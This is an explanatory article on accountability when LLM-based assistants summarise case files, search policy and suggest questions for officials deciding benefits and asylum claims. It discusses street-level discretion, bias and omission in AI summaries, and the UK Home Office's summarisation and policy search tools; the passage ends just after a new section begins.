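# Keeping AI assistants accountable when they shape the discretion of public officials

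## Official discretion and the points where an AI assistant enters a case

Public agencies decide many individual cases that never reach a judge, such as whether a person receives unemployment benefit, a visa, a disability pension or protection as a refugee. In the United States, they decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The officials who decide these cases apply general laws that usually leave them some choice. Some now have an AI assistant, which is software that helps with a case but does not formally decide it. Most of these assistants are built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An assistant may summarise the file, look up a rule, suggest a question or draft a letter. The official still signs the decision, but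 by then the assistant may have changed what the official read, considered and wrote, and it is not obvious who should answer for those changes.

### What discretion is and who holds it

The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis gave a standard definition of discretion in his book *Discretionary Justice* (1969). A public officer has discretion, he wrote, whenever the effective limits on the officer's power leave that officer "free to make a choice among possible courses of action or inaction". The word "effective" matters because a limit that nobody enforces does little to narrow an official's choices. The word "inaction" matters too, because an official who decides not to ask a further question, or not to open an attachment, has made a choice that may settle the case and may leave no trace in the file. Lawyers often use "discretion" more narrowly, to mean an official's freedom to choose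 between several decisions that the law permits.

Officials low in the hierarchy hold much of this discretion. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. He argued that their decisions, routines and the shortcuts they adopt under pressure are in effect the policy. Even when a legislature creates an entitlement, what a claimant gets depends a good deal on the official who handles the claim.

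The argument starts from working conditions. Rules leave workers with discretion, partly because there are so many of them. Welfare regulations in the departments Lipsky described were encyclopedic and changed constantly, so staff could keep to the most basic ones and had to choose among the rest. Agencies had vague or conflicting goals, and managers could not measure well whether workers were meeting them. Caseloads were so heavy that workers often acted without considering whether more information would be worth the effort of getting it. Workers in that position sort clients into types, ration their attention and develop a sense of who deserves more of it. Most clients cannot go elsewhere, so they have little power to correct any of this. When a whole office copes in the same way, its habits become the service the public receives.

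One of Lipsky's cases shows how hard it is to remove discretion by rule. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, adopted a procedure meant to end staff choice in assigning tenants. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the plan and wanted to keep helping their traditional clientele, elderly poor white people who lived in the better projects. They told the applicants they favoured how to qualify as emergencies, interpreted the exceptions generously, and located some files while others stayed lost. The plan failed, and much of the discretion moved into the handling of information, such as who heard about an exception and whose file was found, which is also the kind of information an AI assistant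 handles.

Lipsky expected workers to behave differently under different conditions, for instance in a legal services office that let its lawyers take only four or five cases at a time. An assistant that saves time may not relieve the pressure or improve decisions, for two reasons Lipsky gave. Demand for public services tends to rise until it has used up the supply, and freeing workers from routine chores does not necessarily improve their dealings with clients.

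### The case for discretion and the case against it

No rule-maker can foresee every case. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, described how a rule can fail: it may not cover the situation, it may conflict with another rule, it may defeat its own purpose, or it may produce a result that most people find unjust. Discretion lets the official handling the case correct these failures. Legislatures also grant discretion for more practical reasons. They may expect officials to learn from many cases what a good rule would be, or they may fail to agree on a rule and leave the problem to officials. Lipsky added that the public wants agencies to be impartial but also to show compassion for special circumstances, which no fixed formula can fully supply.

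The same freedom may also let in favouritism, mood and prejudice. Davis thought injustice was worst where rules gave little guidance and an official's emotions or loyalties could take over. He wanted to limit discretion, not abolish it. *Discretionary Justice*, Remington's 1969 review of the book of the same title, explains that Davis held that every governmental decision has an optimum point between strict rule and total discretion. Davis wanted agencies to find that point and then control the remaining discretion, mainly by confining it with rules, structuring it with open procedures, and checking it through supervision and review.

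The sociologist Reiss (1970), in *Culp*, another review of the book, complained that Davis never said how to find the optimum, offered no before-and-after evidence that tighter control produced more justice, and overlooked the arbitrariness that rules themselves can cause. Reiss also argued that it is often impossible to demonstrate an injustice to a single person, even where the treatment of that person's group as a whole shows plain discrimination. An office whose discretion is policed one case at a time could therefore win every individual appeal and still be treating some people worse than others.

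Magesh and colleagues describe "benefits roulette", where the outcome may depend more on which adjudicator gets the claim than on its facts, and they cite an estimate that 44% of US food stamp denials are wrong. Figures like that make software attractive because a program might at least treat like cases alike, but language models do not do so automatically. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had several models prioritize people seeking help with homelessness, using real records. The priorities were extremely inconsistent between runs and between models, and they also differed from the vulnerability scores already used in that field. Confidentiality limited the study to models that the researchers could run locally, and newer models may do better, but an agency that wants consistency would have to test for it.

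### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" for almost any virtue in government, but Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, either a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. Consequences can be informal, and many ombudsmen secure redress for complainants even though they cannot impose sanctions. But some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Bovens therefore did not treat transparency as enough, since publishing a document gives forums information but does not require any of them to examine it.

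Applying this scheme to an AI assistant requires identifying who fills each role. The software cannot be the actor, because a forum cannot make it answer for a decision or bear the consequences. The caseworker can be the actor, but a caseworker who relied on a summary cannot explain why it left out a document the caseworker never saw. The vendor might be able to explain the omission, as might the manager who chose the assistant's settings and so took over some of the discretion, but they may have no obligation to answer to the claimant's forum.

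### The steps of a case

Unemployment insurance in the United States is a convenient example because its steps are well documented. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, explains in *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Good Cause Quits Definitions* that every state disqualifies workers who quit without good cause, but states mostly define good cause for themselves. Even states with identical laws can interpret them quite differently, according to *Nonmonetary Eligibility*, an older US Department of Labor comparison of state provisions.

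Dana Kowal, a hypothetical claimant, worked nights as an aide in a care home and quit after seven months. On her claim form she says she left because she disliked the weekend rota, the commute was long, and there were never enough staff at night, so that she twice lifted residents alone and thought somebody would get hurt. The employer replies that staffing met the required level, that Kowal never raised a safety concern, and that she left after a quarrel about weekends. The file also contains the night rosters for her last two months and a text message in which she told a supervisor that she "can't keep doing nights alone". Her state accepts hazardous working conditions as good cause for quitting, as Colorado, Kansas and Michigan do according to the department's comparison.

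The US Department of Labor publishes a handbook for reviewing the quality of such decisions. Under its March 2012 revision, the adjudicator must establish why the claimant left on that particular day and whether a reasonably prudent person would have done the same. The adjudicator must also look at the conditions of work and at what the claimant did to fix them before leaving, unless trying would have been futile. Claimants often give a "laundry list" of grievances, and the adjudicator must identify the primary one. If it concerns working conditions, the adjudicator must contact the employer. Two careful adjudicators could still disagree, because these requirements don't settle whether one text message counts as an attempt to fix the problem, or whether two lifts without help made the job dangerous enough to leave.

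| Step | The official's task in Kowal's claim | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Question Kowal and the employer about staffing, incidents and complaints | It can suggest topics and draft follow-up questions. |
| Reading the file | Find what matters in the forms, rosters and messages | It can summarise the documents, as a Home Office tool does for asylum interviews in the UK. |
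| Finding the rule | Identify the state's good-cause provision and the guidance on unsafe work | It can search the law and guidance and return a passage or an answer. |
| Weighing | Judge whose account to believe and how serious the danger was | It can set out the points on each side and flag contradictions. |
| Deciding | Grant or deny the benefit | It can recommend an outcome. |
| Giving reasons | Tell both parties which facts and which law led to the result | It can draft the explanation. |
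| Review | Examine the decision on appeal or in a quality audit | It can pick out decisions that may contain errors. |

Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to build an assistant for the first of these steps. One language model takes the claimant's and employer's statements and proposes topics for follow-up, such as a point on which the two disagree. The adjudicator selects topics or adds instructions. A second model then drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. In Kowal's case, the first model might include the remark about night staffing among several topics, or it might leave it out.

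Real cases do not follow the order of the table. Schneider pointed out that an official cannot tell which facts are relevant without some idea of which rule applies, so even the early questions involve a legal judgement. Schneider also explained that the first decision-maker has so much power because a reviewer can look up the law again, but it is seldom practical to gather the evidence again. The first official's choices about what to hear and what to believe therefore tend to stand.

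Unemployment claims have some protection against this. A claimant or employer who appeals gets a hearing before an administrative law judge, an executive-branch official who can ask new questions. If no one appeals, the decision rests on the questions the first adjudicator thought to ask, and auditors will probably never see the file. The US Department of Labor's handbook required large states, those with at least 100,000 such determinations a year, to review at least 100 each quarter. A state that does only the minimum would review at most four in a thousand. An assistant that changes how officials gather facts and read files therefore affects the work that is least likely to be corrected later.

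### Assistants, risk scores and automated decisions

Agencies used other kinds of software on these cases long before language models. A statistical risk score, for example, predicts a future event from patterns in past records. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The tool combines 460 predictors into a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. At the time of the study, a score of 20 corresponded to a 35% chance of removal and any score below 9 to less than 5%. The team still makes the decision, and it sees the score as a separate number on a screen and can disagree with it. An AI assistant, by contrast, produces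 text about the case in the same form as the official's own notes and reasons. Once an official has pasted that text into the file, a later reader may not be able to tell the two apart.

In a fully automated decision, no official judges the individual case before the result takes effect. This may do little harm where the rule leaves nothing to judge. In a 1969 passage that Reiss quotes, Davis observed that computers did most of the work on old-age and survivors' claims at the Social Security Administration because the answers were so settled. Automation is much riskier where the facts are in dispute. Magesh and colleagues recount that a system Michigan introduced in 2013 to identify fraudulent unemployment claims led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

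Whether software assists with a decision or makes it depends on what the official does as well as on the software. If Kowal's adjudicator approved every recommendation unread, the process would in effect be automatic. A less extreme failure is automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or failing to look further, when other available evidence shows that the output is wrong. The adjudicator would show automation bias if a summary gave "weekend rota" as Kowal's reason for leaving and the adjudicator denied the claim without opening the text message. Researchers have run experiments to measure how often officials make this kind of mistake.

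## Summarising the case file

Agencies have good reasons to want summaries, despite the risk of automation bias. An asylum interview in the UK can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more, and the records of an older person in social care may go back decades. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, points out that people have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know about important details in their records.

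### How a model shortens a file

The software gives the model a single text containing the agency's instructions (the prompt) and the transcript. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes the summary one token at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the prompt, the transcript and the summary so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, and the step repeats until the summary ends. Training has made models good at producing text that people accept as a summary, but nothing in this procedure requires the model to list the facts in the transcript and account for each one. If a file is too long to process at once, the software may summarise it in parts and then summarise those summaries, so a fact can be lost at either stage.

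The prompt strongly affects the summary. Asking for a page under the headings "family", "journey" and "fear of return" will produce a different text from asking for a list of the main points. The software also usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same transcript may produce different summaries on different runs.

A summary is meant to leave things out. Cutting 50 pages to two removes 96% of the text, and most of that is no loss. But as Schneider's point about facts and rules implies, choosing which 4% to keep requires some view of which rule applies. A caseworker who starts from the summary has therefore handed part of a legal judgement to whoever or whatever wrote it, probably without thinking of it that way.

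### How a summary can mislead

Suppose Kowal's adjudicator telephones her, and a model then summarises the call together with the forms, the rosters and the text message. The summary might include a fabricated claim, such as that Kowal complained to the state health department. It might distort the evidence, so that two lifts without help become "regularly lifted residents alone", or the employer's story of a quarrel appears as her own admission. It might omit the text message. Or it might state, accurately, that she "cited the weekend rota, her commute and staffing levels". This puts the danger to residents last in what reads like a list of minor complaints, although the adjudicator has to find the primary reason.

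A summary can also easily lose a person's hesitation. If Kowal says that she spoke to her supervisor in March, or perhaps April, and the summary has only "March", she will look dishonest when the employer shows that the supervisor started work in April. This matters a great deal in asylum cases, where officials often judge a claimant's credibility by comparing dates and details across several accounts, so dropping a "perhaps" can create a contradiction that wasn't in what the claimant said.

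A summary can omit the circumstances of an answer in the same way. Tuckett (2026), the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* that some Home Office interviewers had asked applicants to limit their responses, and that interviewers had not explored important facts properly. Inspectors found these problems by going through case files. If a model condenses such an interview to "the claimant gave no further reasons", the caseworker cannot tell that the interviewer had discouraged the claimant from giving any.

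Page references help readers quickly check what a summary says against the original, but they don't show what it leaves out. The only general way to find an omission is to read the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Kowal would notice at once that the text message was missing, and the adjudicator who spoke to her might too, but a colleague who picked up the file a month later would not. Fixed headings help a little, because an empty space under "complaints made to the employer" may prompt a reader to ask about it, but they only cover gaps that the designers foresaw.

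### A test on care records

Omissions are more serious if they fall more heavily on one group of people than on another. Rickman tested for this using real records from a London local authority, in which social workers had described the care needs of older people. The standard was counterfactual fairness, which means that a model's output for a person should be the same as it would have been if only one characteristic, here gender, had been different. For a record x and any possible output y, the condition is roughly:

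P(output = y | record x, written about a woman) = P(output = y | record x, written about a man)

Rickman began with records on 3,046 people and kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words. Rickman then removed those that would not have made sense with the gender changed, such as descriptions mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. A language model rewrote each description with the gender reversed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". A program discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in length, which left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, giving 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, BART and T5, dated from 2019. The other two, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were small open models from 2024. Because both versions of a record held the same facts, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the summarising model.

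Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, but Gemma showed many. It used 15,065 terms for physical health in the men's summaries and 14,391 in the women's, and 3,623 terms for mental health in the men's and 3,351 in the women's. Its summaries described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair, the man was in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the same record had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man had a "complex medical history" and the woman was described as a 78-year-old living alone in a town house.

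On average the gap was modest. For physical health terms, it was about one extra term in every five or six summaries. But in a few cases the missing words may have been the ones that mattered, as in the hospital example.

Invented diagnoses were rare. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original record and found 18 cases, about one in every 1,600 summaries. This indicates that Gemma's gender gap came mainly from leaving out women's conditions rather than making up men's. However, the search covered only diagnoses and the source texts were short, so it doesn't show how often other kinds of invention would occur in summaries of a 50-page interview.

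Rickman did not measure whether a care manager would have given the woman less help after reading her summary. This seems plausible, since managers use these records to decide how quickly to act, but a face-to-face assessment might correct some of the difference. The records also came from one place and one kind of service. Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material, so a model that shows little bias on one kind of document may show more on another.

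Newer models may behave differently, but an agency cannot assume that an upgrade removes the problem. Gemma was five years newer than BART and T5 and showed more gender differences. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, mentions an informal test of four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, in which the errors had gone but the omissions remained. If that pattern holds more widely, the faults left in better models will mostly be omissions, which readers are worst at noticing.

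An agency could repeat Rickman's test on its own model and files, but it would have to adapt the test for asylum claims. Changing a claimant's gender or nationality often changes the legal claim, because the danger the person faces may depend on either. Testers would have to vary something that should make no difference, such as the order in which the claimant told the story.

### The Home Office pilot

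The Home Office decides asylum claims in the UK. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview for the caseworker who will decide the claim. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Home Office has not published the prompt.

The department tried the tool in two eight-week phases in 2024, in two decision-making units chosen because they were available. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. That implies about 72 minutes per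 transcript without the tool and 49 with it. The caseworkers logged their own times.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. So the pilot measured how caseworkers worked with summaries that had already passed a check. Its results on decision quality apply to a live service only if somebody also filters the summaries there.

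In the survey after the first phase, 77% of respondents said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought that it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in the summaries. Ministers and critics have both repeated the 23% figure, but only 26 people answered the survey, so it probably represents six people. The department left out the six responses from the second phase. Some users complained that the summary did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had omitted references to keep the pilot technically simple.

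The Home Office also checked whether the tool affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers scored a sample from each group in Calibre, the department's quality-assurance system, and found a similar proportion satisfactory in both. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality, which is more than this evidence can support. The department did not give the sample size. Even if reviewers had scored all 429 logged cases, and about half of the decisions had been satisfactory, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the review could easily have missed a moderate fall in quality.

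Half is a realistic figure. Calibre scores run from 1 to 5, and the Home Office counts only 1 and 2 as satisfactory. In the year to March 2025, which includes most of the pilot, Tuckett found that 51% of sampled decisions reached that level and that another 7% were unsatisfactory with the wrong outcome. The scores are not very reliable. For the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated a satisfactory rate of 54%, the Home Office calculated 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two.

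The pilot produced even less evidence on bias and over-reliance. The department found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test other characteristics fully. On over-reliance, it interviewed 11 users after the second phase, and none felt that a summary had influenced a decision, though a caseworker who never learned that a summary had omitted a fact would say the same.

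The Home Office itself recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring it continuously in the early stages and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards. It has released little else about the trials. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (June 2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's freedom of information regulator, accepted that the department could withhold material about the evaluation that a member of the public had requested.

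### The rollout and the live checks

The tool went live in late April 2026, although official statements about the date conflicted. On 20 April the minister responsible, Alex Norris, told Parliament that the department had not yet rolled it out. When asked about error rates, Norris (2026) gave the 2024 figures in *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer. Eight days later Norris wrote in one answer that the tool had become operational on 27 April, and in another that it was not yet operational and that analysts planned further evaluations. In October a Home Office spokesperson was still promising updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

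Illingworth quotes the live figures from the Home Office's response to a freedom-of-information request about quality assurance after deployment. Between April and July 2026, the department's subject-matter experts checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%.

Those two numbers leave 19 summaries unaccounted for. Reviewers most likely flagged some of them without failing them. Any summary that fails or is flagged goes to a second review, where reviewers examined 56 summaries and failed 30. Only 45 had failed the first time, so at least 11 of the 56 were presumably there because of a flag. That leaves up to eight with no known result. If the second review is final, the confirmed failures are 30 out of 203, or 15%. If the first review counts, the rate is 22%, and it would be higher if some of the 19 were bad. Open Rights Group gave both percentages, and the Electronic Immigration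 Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the group found the exact procedure for failing a summary unclear.

The Home Office explained part of that procedure in September 2026. Reviewers score each summary on five criteria, but only two can cause it to fail. A summary fails if the reviewer judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid", or if it scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning its factual agreement with the transcript. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts of the interview, but as Illingworth points out, a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A reviewer could still judge a summary not useful because it missed the central part of the claim. But a summary that describes most of the interview clearly and accurately, and omits one decisive incident, could pass.

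Open Rights Group said the live failure rates were significantly higher than the 9% in the pilot. They are higher, but the two exercises measured different things.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live checks, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Technical specialists | Subject-matter experts |
| Summaries checked | All of them, before use | 203, from an undisclosed total |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for orientation, or consistency of 2 or below |
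| Result | 9% removed | 22% failed the first review |
| Next step | Caseworker worked without the summary | Second review, where 30 of 56 failed |

Missing information counted as a separate fault in the pilot, but it does not on the live form. That change alone should have lowered the live rate, which is a reason to take the rise seriously. But other differences could explain the rise. The live reviewers may have been stricter. They may also have picked summaries that already looked doubtful, as the Home Office has not explained how it chose the 203. The department may also have changed the prompt between 2024 and 2026. To find out whether the tool has got worse, the Home Office would have to mark a random sample of old and new summaries with the same form.

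The share of summaries that anyone checked is also uncertain. Open Rights Group puts it at 0.3%, based on a sample of 203 and an estimated 70,000 cases over the four months. That estimate is four times the monthly average of 17,515 cases handled, and it looks too high as a count of summaries. Tuckett reported that the number of cases waiting for an initial decision had fallen below 50,000 in November 2025, so the monthly figures may count the same case more than once. The true share is probably larger than 0.3% but still small. Caseworkers can also report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

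In April a member of Parliament asked what would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris pointed to the caseworkers' duty to read the evidence and to routine quality checks on interviews and decisions, but did not mention any check of each summary before use. The routine checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents the claimant submitted, but according to Illingworth they do not cover the summary. Faulty summaries of the kind that specialists removed during the pilot therefore now seem to reach the people who decide claims.

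### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

The Home Office responds that the summary is only an aid. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and the spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny added that they cannot use the tools in isolation. If every caseworker reads all the evidence, an omission in the summary should do little harm, because the caseworker will find the missing fact in the transcript.

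The department does not require caseworkers to check the tool's summary against the original, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing by an Open Rights Group campaigner and a university researcher. A caseworker can read the transcript, as the rules demand, without comparing it with the summary. But a caseworker who reads the summary first will come to the transcript with an idea of what the claim is about, and may skim a page that does not seem to fit.

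The time saving is harder to reconcile with the department's position. Ministers cite the 23 minutes as a benefit of the tool, but caseworkers saved them by spending less time reviewing transcripts, and the safeguard depends on that review. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record.

That goes slightly too far. The Home Office designed the tool partly to help caseworkers refamiliarise themselves with a case, and some users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. In Tuckett's survey of caseworkers, 73% said that their unit always or often used a model called "interview-decide", in which the interviewer normally also decides the claim. A caseworker who conducted the interview has already heard every answer, so replacing a second reading with a summary may do little harm. Knowing the outline can also help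 someone read a long document faster without skipping any of it. The pilot did not record how much of the transcript anyone read, so its results cannot distinguish these explanations from skimming.

One detail does favour the critics. Some users said that they saved hardly any time because the summary had no references to the transcript. Presumably they spent the time looking for the passages themselves. Adding references would be sensible because it would make checking quicker, but it would not reveal facts that the summary omits.

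Working conditions also make caseworkers less likely to read documents in full. Tuckett found that 84% of the caseworkers who answered the survey thought senior managers prioritised quantity, while 2% thought they prioritised quality. Managers had raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. Caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months, so many of those using the summaries will have little experience of what a summary should contain. Lipsky described much the same pressures, and the caseworkers with the least time to check a summary of a 50-page transcript will be the most tempted to use one.

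Even without the tool, however, caseworkers do not read every case carefully. In August and September 2025, before the rollout, an internal team sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 rested on insufficient evidence. Tired caseworkers also overlook facts in long transcripts, and a summary may sometimes include one they would have missed. To show whether the tool helps on balance, the Home Office would have to compare caseworkers with and without unfiltered summaries, on cases where independent readers had agreed beforehand which facts mattered. It has not published such a test.

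There is also no clear evidence that the time saved has led to faster decisions. The Electronic Immigration Network reports an Open Rights Group analysis that found the monthly number of initial decisions after April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases could all have caused these changes, so they do not show that the tool slowed decisions.

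Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, whose use is probably unlawful according to a legal opinion the group commissioned. Suspension would stop the tool's faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, but some caseworkers might turn to other software, whose summaries nobody samples. Inspectors working for Tuckett found that staff had already used Copilot and ChatGPT improperly in asylum interviews and decision letters, and 15% of the caseworkers surveyed said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones.

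## Answering policy questions, suggesting enquiries and recommending outcomes

The Home Office also gives asylum caseworkers an assistant that answers questions about policy. An official who gets a clear answer may apply it without opening the policy, so the wording of the answer can affect the decision. Other assistants influence decisions more directly, by suggesting what to ask a claimant or recommending who should get help.

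### How a policy search tool writes an answer

A language model that answers from its training alone may give a rule that has since changed or that applies in another state. Developers usually deal with this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents before answering.

The work starts before anyone asks a question. A program splits the policy documents into passages, often a paragraph or two long. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a caseworker types a question, the same model turns the question into numbers too, and the program measures how far the question q lies from each passage p:

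distance(q, p) = √[(q₁ − p₁)² + (q₂ − p₂)² + … + (qₙ − pₙ)²]

The program picks the few passages with the shortest distances and pastes them into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer only from them. A language model then writes the answer token by token, as it would write a summary. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for behavioural health organisations that uses this distance to match a client's needs against a database of more than 1,300 vetted services.

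In *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*, Nava, a US company that builds software for public services, describes a chatbot for caseworkers who help people apply for benefits. The developers used only official documents that the caseworkers had trained on and instructed the model, if these contained no answer, to say that it did not know. The model lists the paragraphs it used, and an ordinary program, rather than the model, copies the quotations from the source and adds a link. This makes invented quotations unlikely, but the model can still misread a genuine paragraph or never receive the relevant one.

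### How a genuine quotation can support a wrong answer

Suppose Kowal's adjudicator asks a tool of this kind whether a claimant must complain to the employer before quitting over unsafe work. The passage in the state's manual whose embedding is closest to the question requires claimants to have tried to fix the problem. The manual makes an exception where trying would have been futile, but the exception comes four paragraphs later, under the heading "reasonable alternatives", and mentions neither complaints nor safety. Its embedding is therefore further from the question, and the program leaves it out. The model writes that claimants must complain first and cites the manual. If the adjudicator follows the link, they will find a passage that supports the answer.

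The same thing can happen if one passage ends with the rule and the next begins with "However". Longer passages make this less likely, but they match specific questions less closely and take longer to check. Nava's developers tried several ways of splitting their documents, looking for quotations that caseworkers could read easily and passages that gave the model enough information. Even if the exception reaches the model, the model may leave it out of a three-sentence answer.

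Someone who searches the manual by hand can also miss the exception, but they see the surrounding page and have some idea of how much of the manual they haven't read.

A search tool can also present guidance as binding law. Tools that use embeddings rank passages by how close their meaning is to the question, regardless of legal authority. An agency's documents may include a statute, regulations, a staff manual and old training slides, and the manual will often rank above the statute because its wording is closer to caseworkers' questions. Where the manual has the phrase "should normally expect" a complaint, the model may shorten this to "claimants must complain". The adjudicator would then treat a complaint as a legal requirement, even though the law left that point open. Developers can reduce this risk by labelling every passage with its legal status and date and showing the labels next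 to the answer.

### The Home Office's policy search tool

The Asylum Policy Search tool answers typed questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's country policy and information notes. These contain evidence about a country and the department's view of who is in danger there, but they do not settle individual claims. A note might conclude that women can generally move safely to another city, and then list the circumstances in which they cannot. If the tool's answer gave only the conclusion, it would mislead a caseworker whose case involved one of those circumstances.

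The Home Office tried the tool from October to December 2024 with 50 caseworkers, who logged 270 cases, and compared them with 30 who searched in the usual way and logged 214. Caseworkers with the tool spent an average of 37 minutes less per case on country research, saving about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The groups had a similar mix of nationalities and grounds for claiming asylum, so easier cases probably do not explain the saving, but caseworkers again recorded their own times.

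The 12 minutes before the interview may matter more than the 25 afterwards, because that is when the caseworker is working out what to ask. If the assistant's answer leaves out an exception, the claimant may never be asked about it.

In the survey after the pilot, 79% of the 39 respondents were confident that the policy search tool represented the notes accurately and 5%, or two people, were not. Only 54% said they would keep using it, compared with 65% for the summary tool, even though policy search saved more time. Some respondents saw no benefit over searching the notes directly, and 75% thought further development, such as adding more sources, could make the tool more useful. The Home Office said it had deliberately limited the tool's functions so that caseworkers would not rely on it too much.

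As with the summaries, users' confidence is weak evidence of accuracy. The error rates that Norris gave Parliament in April 2026 did not cover policy search. By then, according to Open Rights Group, every asylum decision-maker had been able to use the search tool for about nine months.

Open Rights Group also found that the Home Office had no quality check on the text the tool generates. Norris told Parliament that subject-matter experts and the department's country policy team were still testing the tool. Both statements could be true if the experts test it with their own questions and nobody reviews the answers that caseworkers receive. A better check should be fairly easy, since the department logs every question. Experts could draw a random sample from the log, compare each answer with the full note, and count the missing exceptions.

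Caseworkers had training on the tool before its launch, but as of April 2026 the department had no standard operating procedure for using it, Norris confirmed. The Home Office's evaluation says caseworkers also need to open the full note. But according to Alsherif and Deen, nothing requires them to check the tool's answer against it, as with the summaries.

### A benefits chatbot in Los Angeles

Staff may not use an assistant they are given. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot in Los Angeles County. The 61 caseworkers, from six organisations, help claimants and do not decide claims for the state. The chatbot was part of a website they used to check which benefits and tax credits a client might get.

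About 65% of those with access, roughly 40 people, used the tool. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, about one a week. Use fell during the pilot. It was higher at organisations that processed new clients quickly than at those that worked with the same clients for a long time. The heaviest users were at sites where staff took part in the training and the organisation kept promoting the tool.

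Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons why caseworkers didn't use the chatbot. Some ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others already knew the answer or preferred to look at a programme's official website. The chatbot couldn't list local shelters or hotlines, which clients often needed. Some caseworkers also worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. Those who used the chatbot liked its speed and visible sources, and some used it to double-check what they were about to tell a client.

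Opinions of the chatbot were mixed. Nava asked caseworkers how likely they were to recommend it, on a scale from 0 to 10, and 40% answered 9 or 10. The "net promoter score", which subtracts the percentage who answered 6 or below from that figure, was 11, so about 29% must have answered 6 or below. Results on whether the chatbot made the caseworkers' jobs less taxing were inconclusive, partly because too few people answered the final survey. Nava's headline claim that the chatbot improves accuracy comes from a separate randomised experiment with hypothetical questions, which did not measure how often the chatbot was right in the field.

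Low use limits both the harm and the good an assistant can do. It also makes the assistant harder to oversee. Where use is optional, the assistant will have influenced only some of an office's cases, and unless the office records which ones in the case files, a reviewer will not know which cases to compare.

### How the next question can settle a case

A search tool affects which rule the official applies, while an assistant that suggests questions affects the facts the official applies it to. A decision based on the wrong facts is still unsound even if the rule is correct.

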